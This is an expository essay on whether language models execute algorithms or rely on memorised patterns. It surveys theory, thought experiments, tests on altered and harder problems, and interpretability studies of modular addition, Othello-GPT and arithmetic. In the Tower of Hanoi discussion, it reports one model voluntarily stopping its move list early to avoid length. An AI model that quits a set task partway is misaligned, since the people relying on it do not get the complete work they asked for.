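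Liu and colleagues proved that such shortcuts exist very widely, and found in experiments that networks learn them through training. These shortcuts can be exact. Combining instructions in pairs gives the right answer for every list within its range, so it is an algorithm by the usual definition, though not the one a person would use. The number of layers limits its range. A network with exactly enough layers for ten rounds can't finish a list of 2,000 instructions, and an observer might take this failure as proof that it had only memorised examples.

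Theorists have more recently tried to narrow these gaps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer becomes considerably more powerful if its number of layers grows even as slowly as log n, the same rate as the rounds of pairing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares written steps with steps that a network carries out internally. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) compares transformers with recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running state forward. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines when a transformer can do without written steps.

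*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses what transformers can learn through training, not only what they can express. As its title indicates, it proves that they can learn step-by-step reasoning that carries over to longer problems than those in training. Such a result is more relevant to the dispute than a proof that suitable weights exist. But a theorem about learning has to simplify the network and the task, and large language models are much more complex than those simplified cases.

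### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument is about the data a system learns from, so it would apply to any architecture. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

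The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, it can reply with the sort of praise that B used to send. But one day a bear chases A, who picks up some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have nothing useful to say, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

The story illustrates the point about form and meaning that the parrots paper later took up. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the forms of a language and what speakers intend to communicate, and they argue that a model trained only on text has access only to the forms.

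This argument is partly right. In a mirror image of our world, where people use "left" for what we call right, the books would be word for word the same as ours, so the octopus could read all of them without finding out which hand is the left one. But it could learn that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand, and which way to turn to get back to the start of a described route. It could answer any question that A put in words. The facts that text leaves undetermined may therefore matter a good deal to a theory of meaning but make little difference to the conversation.

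In the bear example, though, Bender and Koller predicted a failure that anyone could observe. The prediction depends on how much the octopus has read. Two people's telegrams may contain nothing about fighting bears, but the text used to train language models contains a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons, and current chatbots answer such questions sensibly. Someone who still says that the chatbot doesn't mean anything by its answer can't use the bear as evidence, and has to rely entirely on the definition of meaning.

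Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment also provides little evidence about algorithms. The form of the symbols contains nearly everything needed for arithmetic. A machine that has learned column addition from strings of digits can add, even if it has never seen two apples next to three apples. A model could therefore lack meaning in their sense and still follow exact rules.

### Pearl's ladder

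Judea Pearl's complaint that current systems only fit curves to data also rests on a claim about what data contain. He arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung holds questions of association, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer is low. The middle rung holds questions of intervention, such as how likely a storm is if someone pushes the needle down by hand. The top rung holds counterfactual questions, such as whether yesterday's storm would still have come if the air pressure had stayed high.

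Data from one rung is generally not enough to answer questions from a higher one. Suppose the needle is low on half of all days, and storms follow on 80 per cent of those days and 20 per cent of the others. Two theories fit these figures equally well: either the needle causes storms, or low air pressure causes both the low needle and the storms. If someone pushes the needle down on days chosen at random, the first theory predicts storms on 80 per cent of those days. The second predicts storms on 50 per cent, the ordinary rate, because pushing the needle doesn't change the air pressure. No number of further observations of the same kind can show which theory is right, whatever method is used to fit curves to them.

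The argument is decisive for a program that has only a table of needle readings and storms. But a language model learns from text, and people often write about interventions. Medical journals report what happened when doctors gave a drug to randomly chosen patients, and a textbook may explain that moving the needle doesn't change the weather. In one sense the model still has only associations between words, but many of those words describe the results of experiments. Pearl's mathematics does not rule out learning causal knowledge that people have worked out and written down.

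A defender of Pearl can answer that repeating causal facts is not the same as reasoning about causes. A model might correctly state that barometers don't cause storms, because thousands of authors have used the example, and still fail on an unfamiliar mechanism. That may be true of some models, but it is a claim about what a model does with its training text. Testing it would require describing a new mechanism to the model and asking what would happen if someone changed a part of it.

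The argument also assumes that the learner only observes. A model working as a programming agent can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the error goes away, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Its data then include the effects of its own actions, though it may or may not draw the right conclusions from them.

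## Tests on altered and harder problems

Asking a model about an unfamiliar mechanism is one example of a common kind of test. The tester takes a problem the model can solve and changes something that shouldn't matter to a procedure for solving it, such as the wording, the size, or how often people write about similar problems. A machine that adds in columns gets 47 + 38 right whether the numbers count apples or buses, and can also add longer numbers, whereas one that relies on remembered examples should do worse the less a problem resembles them.

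The test assumes that nothing else goes wrong. Even a model with a perfect procedure for the problem could misread the question, lose its place or make a mistake in writing out the answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested models with ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of two, "cat" becomes "ecv". Decoding means moving every letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message is about. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely sequence of words. So GPT-4 was doing more than moving letters, though it must have made some use of them, since nobody could guess an unlikely sequence of words without them. It may have combined partial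 decoding with a guess at the likely wording, much as a speech recogniser combines the sound with the probability of the words.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave models ordinary tasks under unusual assumptions, such as addition in base nine. The procedure is the same as in base ten, except that carrying happens at nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 38, for example, 7 and 8 make one nine with six left over, so the last digit is 6 and the 1 carries, giving 86. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten but much worse in base nine.

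*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school word problems into templates that could be filled with new names and numbers. It also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. Subtracting the small kiwis is a mistake in interpreting the problem, and a solver with a perfect procedure for arithmetic could still make it by assuming that school problems mention only relevant facts.

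The models in these experiments are now well out of date. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a probable sequence of words.

### People on the same kinds of test

Changes that should make no difference to logic affect people too. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. For example, if no nutritional things are inexpensive and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, it follows that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. The percentages of arguments that people accepted were:

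| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid argument | 71 | 10 |

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias. Logic also affected the answers, since people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusions were believable.

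Griggs and Cox (1982) found an even larger effect of wording with a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards and must choose which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct cards are the A and the one showing a number other than 3. No participant solved this version. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, nearly three quarters chose correctly, although the logic was the same.

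Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) reported similar effects of content in language models. If such effects proved that a system had no procedure for logic, they would prove the same about people. Some psychologists think that people rarely apply logical rules in these tasks. But many people who fail Wason's puzzle can see their mistake once someone explains it, so the test measures what they usually do more than what they can do. Pinker and Prince defended children's knowledge of the past tense in the same way. A drop in accuracy after a change of wording therefore shows that the wording influenced the answer, but other things may have influenced it too.

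### The Tower of Hanoi

Testers can also make a problem larger without changing its rules or wording. The best-known study to do this is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Apple. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

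The number of moves grows quickly. Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 must all be on the spare peg. The player then moves the largest disk and puts the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. Each number is one less than a power of two, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. The formula still holds with each added disk, because 2 × (2^(n−1) − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

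The Apple researchers gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. At seven or eight disks the models began to fail, and with more disks their success fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less intermediate text, although they were well below their length limits.

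Two other findings seemed to count against the idea that the models were using a real algorithm. The models did no better when the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could solve the 31-move Hanoi puzzle, also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

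### What a small error rate does

Suppose a system follows the right procedure but makes a mistake on a fixed fraction of its moves. If each move is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the solution, the probability of finishing is

P(success) = p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success with 1 error in 100 moves | Success with 1 error in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
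| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the probability of success, so even a system that follows the algorithm can go from usually succeeding to almost always failing within a few disks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, proposed that a model running a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one matching patterns should collapse suddenly. But they also give a version of this formula, which predicts a sudden collapse from a steady error rate alone.

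However, a steady error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came after about 40 moves. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 46 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. If it had used one procedure with one error rate, the first mistake should have come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. The larger puzzles seem to have made each move less reliable or led the model to use a different method.

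Errors of this kind can also be corrected from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks a language model for one move at a time and gives it only the information it needs for that move. It repeats each question until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If there is only one tempting wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

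1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 0.99 and k is 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, and the whole puzzle has about a 99 per cent chance of success. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for this. The experiment shows that a system can run an algorithm exactly even if one of its components often makes mistakes. An ordinary program divided up the task and counted the votes, though, so the result doesn't show that a language model can follow an algorithm for a million steps alone.

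### Replies to the Apple study

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had marked models as failing these cases. They later removed those cases, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

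Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves run into limits on output. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. The Apple researchers therefore dropped their results for more than 12. But the final list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at that size. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would explain unfinished lists, but not the wrong moves that Apple's simulator found early in the solutions.

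Lawsen also asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. Writing an algorithm and executing it are different abilities, and both are reasonable to test. A person asked for all 32,767 moves would also do better to write a program, but the original experiment measured execution.

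Later tests avoid some of these problems. In a 2026 prompt for the same puzzle, *A model of errors in transformers* uses ten disks with shuffled labels and asks for only the first 30 moves. The prompt explains how to find each move by writing its number in binary, where the position of the lowest 1 gives the disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. *LEAD* (2026) asks the model for the position of the disks after every move, which makes it possible to distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

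Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave a different reply in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. He called the Apple results wrong and blamed a quirk in how companies had trained older models. He said the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onwards and that it would be interesting to look at the results again. Bubeck works for the company that makes these models, and he gave no figures for a rerun. But the researchers Quanta interviewed, including critics of AI reasoning, agreed that the newest models may not share the failures of earlier ones.

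### Newer models and longer procedures

Utsho and colleagues ran nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty on six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of all cases and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent, but performance fell sharply at the harder levels. It also varied by puzzle, with GPT-5 Pro solving logic problems up to the sixth level but Sudoku only at the first. A single general method of search should have helped with both, so this is some evidence that the model's methods were specific to each kind of problem. All six models are older than GPT-5.5, so the results don't contradict Bubeck.

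In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 openly available models on problems that came with the method. Each model received two numbers and a list of simple calculations, such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and had to give the final result. Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent with 5 steps to 20 per cent with 95. This was a slower decline than if every step had the same chance of error, in which case 63 per cent at 5 steps would imply about 0.02 per cent at 95. Results varied widely between models, and a few scored very low even on short lists.

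Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones. The models clearly differed here from an ordinary computer program, which retrieves an old variable as reliably as a new one. Other failures are weaker evidence of the models' method. Some multiplication lists led to numbers above 10^190, and on the longest lists the models were about 25 points less likely to give any readable answer. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

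In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (January 2026), Ben Slama and Armetta examined what happens when a model masters every step. They trained versions of a small Llama model to multiply four- to six-digit numbers by a single digit, writing out the working. A version trained only on complete examples got 13.5 per cent right. One trained first on the separate steps, such as picking out a digit or multiplying two digits, got 42.1 per cent right.

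By then the model performed each step correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. If mistakes in those steps were the only problem, it should have multiplied five-digit numbers correctly about 91 per cent of the time. Most of its failures must therefore have come from combining the steps, for example from losing track of which digit came next. This shows that a model can perform each step reliably and still fail at the whole procedure, but this model has only 3 billion weights, so the same can't be assumed of larger ones.

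*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found contrary evidence in a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, using puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model wrote intermediate text in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested had begun to write less once the puzzles became hard enough. It listed which blocks had to come off before each one it needed, and dealt with them in order. It also kept up its performance when the researchers disguised the puzzle as an abstract problem about graphs. The paper concludes that the model works through the problem step by step like an algorithm. The success on disguised puzzles is better evidence for this than the written steps, because the text a model writes may not match what it computes.

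### What correct answers can show

In a common type of logic problem, the model must decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. A model that usually answers "satisfiable" can score well without solving the problems, so *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) also requires the model to supply values that make the formula true, which a program can check.

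Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found a subtler problem when they tested models on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked solvers to state the rule as well as give the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but Quanta Magazine reports that they often relied on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In an invented example, the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, which is also the leftmost shape in every grid. A model that keeps the leftmost shape gets full marks, but would fail if the largest shape were on the right. People stated the intended rule more often than the models did. When the models received images, they gave fewer correct answers but sometimes described the right rule and then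 failed to apply it, so accuracy alone could also underestimate them.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models mostly do what he calls "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning. On his view, newer models can follow more steps mainly because they have learned from more examples. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model's step-by-step explanations imitate those in its training text. These accounts explain well why models succeed on familiar problems, but less well why they succeed on tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer.

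*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested models with invented languages. One prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English and asked for a story in a new language built from them. A control prompt gave the same list but asked for an ordinary English story. If models merely repeated the prompt, both versions should have produced similar numbers of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 57 per cent of all letter pairs in the invented language and 0.2 per cent in the English story. OLMo, and Qwen with its reasoning switched on, showed similar differences. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did not reliably distinguish the two tasks.

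Some models also translated sentences exactly into an invented language after reading only a description of its rules. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. This is strong evidence against the view that a model's output depends only on which words and letters usually occur together. It is weaker evidence that the models follow an algorithm, because they often broke the rules, and the researchers counted movement in the right direction as success. The researchers also accept that the behaviour could still be called pattern matching if there is no limit on how abstract a pattern can be.

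Tests like these can rule out shortcuts that stop working when the problem changes, but they can't distinguish between methods that always give the same answers. For example, if one machine adds in columns and another rounds to multiples of five and then uses the final digits, both will give the same answer to every sum of two numbers up to 99.

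## What researchers find inside trained networks

Researchers have to look inside a machine to distinguish two methods that give the same answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that does this for neural networks. Researchers can read every weight and every activation, which is the number a unit passes on for a particular input, but a large network has billions of these numbers, and nobody has labelled them.

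### Reading activations and changing them

One method is to train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some quantity from a network's activations, such as the sum of two numbers in the prompt. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that quantity. But the network may not use that information, in which case removing it would not change the network's output. A complicated probe might also compute the quantity itself from activations that contain little more than the original input.

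The other method is to change an activation and measure the effect on the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) saved a language model's activations on "21 + 17 =". They then ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activations with the saved ones, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. If the swap has a large effect, that component must contribute to the answer.

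Editing an activation gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because it shows whether the activation affects the output. The result can still mislead, since an edit may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Edits are therefore most informative when researchers have predicted exactly how the answer should change.

### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

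The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on pairs left out of training, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the left-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them in accordance with two identities from school trigonometry:

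cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1 o'clock. The wrapping around is automatic because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same point.

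The network then gives every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. In the clock example, 1 o'clock scores 1, 2 o'clock scores 0.87, and 7 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, which leaves little margin between them. The network widens the margin by using five circles, on which a step of one number covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places instead of one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number scores about −2.

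Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five made it perform slightly better, apparently because the rest was left over from memorisation. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines without changing its accuracy.

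Once they knew the method, they could also look for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. From then to about pass 9,400, the circular method gradually took over on the training pairs, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. In the last phase the memorised answers disappeared. Training constantly pushed weights towards zero, which favoured the circular method because it needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without that pressure or something like it, the network never generalised.

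So for thousands of passes the network contained both a lookup table and the beginnings of an algorithm, but a test on new pairs during that time would have suggested that it had only memorised.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks use a different method. It calls the method above the "clock" and the other the "pizza". The pizza method also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, instead of multiplying sines and cosines. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15 degrees clockwise from 12. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 6 and 7 lie on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which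 line the midpoint is nearest to, like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on.

The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their networks with a single circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right and failed on pairs separated by certain distances, as expected if it used the pizza method. With three circles it got 91 per cent. A network of a slightly different design did not have this weakness, and they concluded that it used the clock method.

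Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and grouped all the neurons that used the same circle, rather than studying neurons one at a time. The supposed clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement of midpoints as the pizza network. They argue that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Both sides accept that the networks place numbers on circles, but they disagree about the middle step.

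In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already argued that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. In the networks, each neuron is active for a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one supported by the neurons on all the circles. The number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the number at which the sums wrap around.

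Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Two procedures can share a plan but differ in their steps, just as Marr's cash register and a child can both add from right to left using different numerals. A harder question is whether evidence from inside a network can ever single out one algorithm as the network's own. But every account in this dispute describes a general method that works for pairs the network never saw. The circles also appear outside networks that read numbers as tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features, combined by the same identities, in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

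### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a more complex task than modular addition, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

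Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and the network had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

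They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. The best probes misread about 1.7 per cent of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misread about a quarter. They then changed the activations so that the probe read one square as a different colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. The network was therefore using the board the probes had found.

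Simple probes, which only weigh the activations and add them up, had failed on the same task. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. This has the same structure as exclusive-or, which a simple probe can't compute because it is a single voting unit. When Nanda and colleagues trained simple probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. They could also change the represented owner of a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. Judged by the altered board, the network's predictions contained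 an average of 0.1 errors after such an edit, compared with 2.7 without it.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong form. The evidence that networks represent the Othello board also extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too form a representation of the board.

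### Many local rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT has a representation of the board, but not how it computes one. The obvious method is to start with the opening position and update it after every move. That could take 60 steps in sequence, and the network has only eight layers.

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules whose combined outputs give the answer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the neurons that Lin's group found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 "theirs", meaning that they belong to the player who just moved. This is often right, but if B4 already belonged to that player, for example, nothing in the row changes colour. Other neurons have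 to correct such mistakes.

A later study, Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), reported "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. Maar looked for neurons that seemed to follow rules about which discs to turn over. For a given move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set all the others to their average activation. If the remaining neurons were responsible for turning over discs, the network should still have turned over the right ones. It did no better than when every neuron was set to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. Maar warned that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code might have contained a bug.

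Maar also found that parts of the attention mechanism seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves on which the disc changed colour. A formula based on this idea matched the output of the attention layers for about 82 per cent of occupied squares. Such a mechanism works in much the same way for many squares, so it is closer to a general procedure than a rule about A4, B4 and C4 is.

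Singh and colleagues' results suggest that both views may be partly right. They fitted a small decision tree, a short list of if-then rules, to each neuron. In one of the later layers, which mainly determine whether moves are legal, the trees fitted 913 of 2,048 neurons well. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when they removed the neurons, it did much worse. However, more than half of that layer's neurons didn't fit compact rules, and the trees fitted neurons in earlier layers less well. Maar had tested how the network turns discs over, whereas the strongest evidence for local rules concerns how it recognises legal moves.

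Even local rules may be less haphazard than "bag of heuristics" suggests. An Othello program might contain one short instruction to check every square in each of eight directions. If a computer made all these checks at once, an observer would see hundreds of small rules about particular squares and might not realise that a single instruction had produced them. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT's rules have such a short description, but finding many local rules doesn't by itself rule one out.

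### Good predictions without the underlying law

Training data seem to matter as much as network design. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal about 5 per cent of the time. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarise later tests of such a network by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, where the same moves are legal, but the championship network accepted some moves after one sequence and rejected them after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. Skilled players avoid most legal moves, so its training data included little of what happens after a bad one.

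The version trained on random games did not have these problems, but it still assigned some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability of all illegal moves, instead of checking only the model's top choice. This total was low early in the game and rose to about 7 per cent near the end.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa's group looked for a scientific law instead of the rules of a game. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets until it could predict the next positions well. Johannes Kepler could also do this, from the shapes of the planets' orbits, without knowing the law of gravity that Isaac Newton later found. To test whether the network had learned the law, the researchers gave it small sets of new examples that obeyed it, and compared the network's predictions with those of a learner that already assumed the law. A network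 that had found Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict the forces on planets, but this one got them wrong. The formula that best fitted its predictions wasn't Newton's, and it changed from one sample of data to another.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the network contained nothing like the law, since a network might represent something but not use it when researchers briefly retrain it on a new task. It also doesn't show that prediction never leads to the law. In modular addition, the network had to generalise to pairs it had not seen, and the circular method was an efficient way to do so. A planet's next position usually follows closely from its last few, so learning the forces may not have improved the network's predictions much.

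### How language models add

The networks discussed so far each learned a single task, whereas a language model learns to add as a small part of learning to predict all kinds of text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, none of which had extra training in arithmetic, and reported most of their results for Llama3-8B. They used the swapping method described earlier to find a set of components that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on simple arithmetic. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

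Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when one of the two numbers is in a certain range. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. They switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time, which reduced accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied. They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

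Unlike in the modular addition network, the heuristics were already the main mechanism early in training, and they developed gradually into their final form. Llama3-8B's tokenization also makes column addition harder. Each whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model would have to recover the digits of "226" before it could add them separately.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar finding in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit. A review of the underlying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, mentions a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. If the estimate places the sum in the nineties, the only answer ending in 5 is 95.

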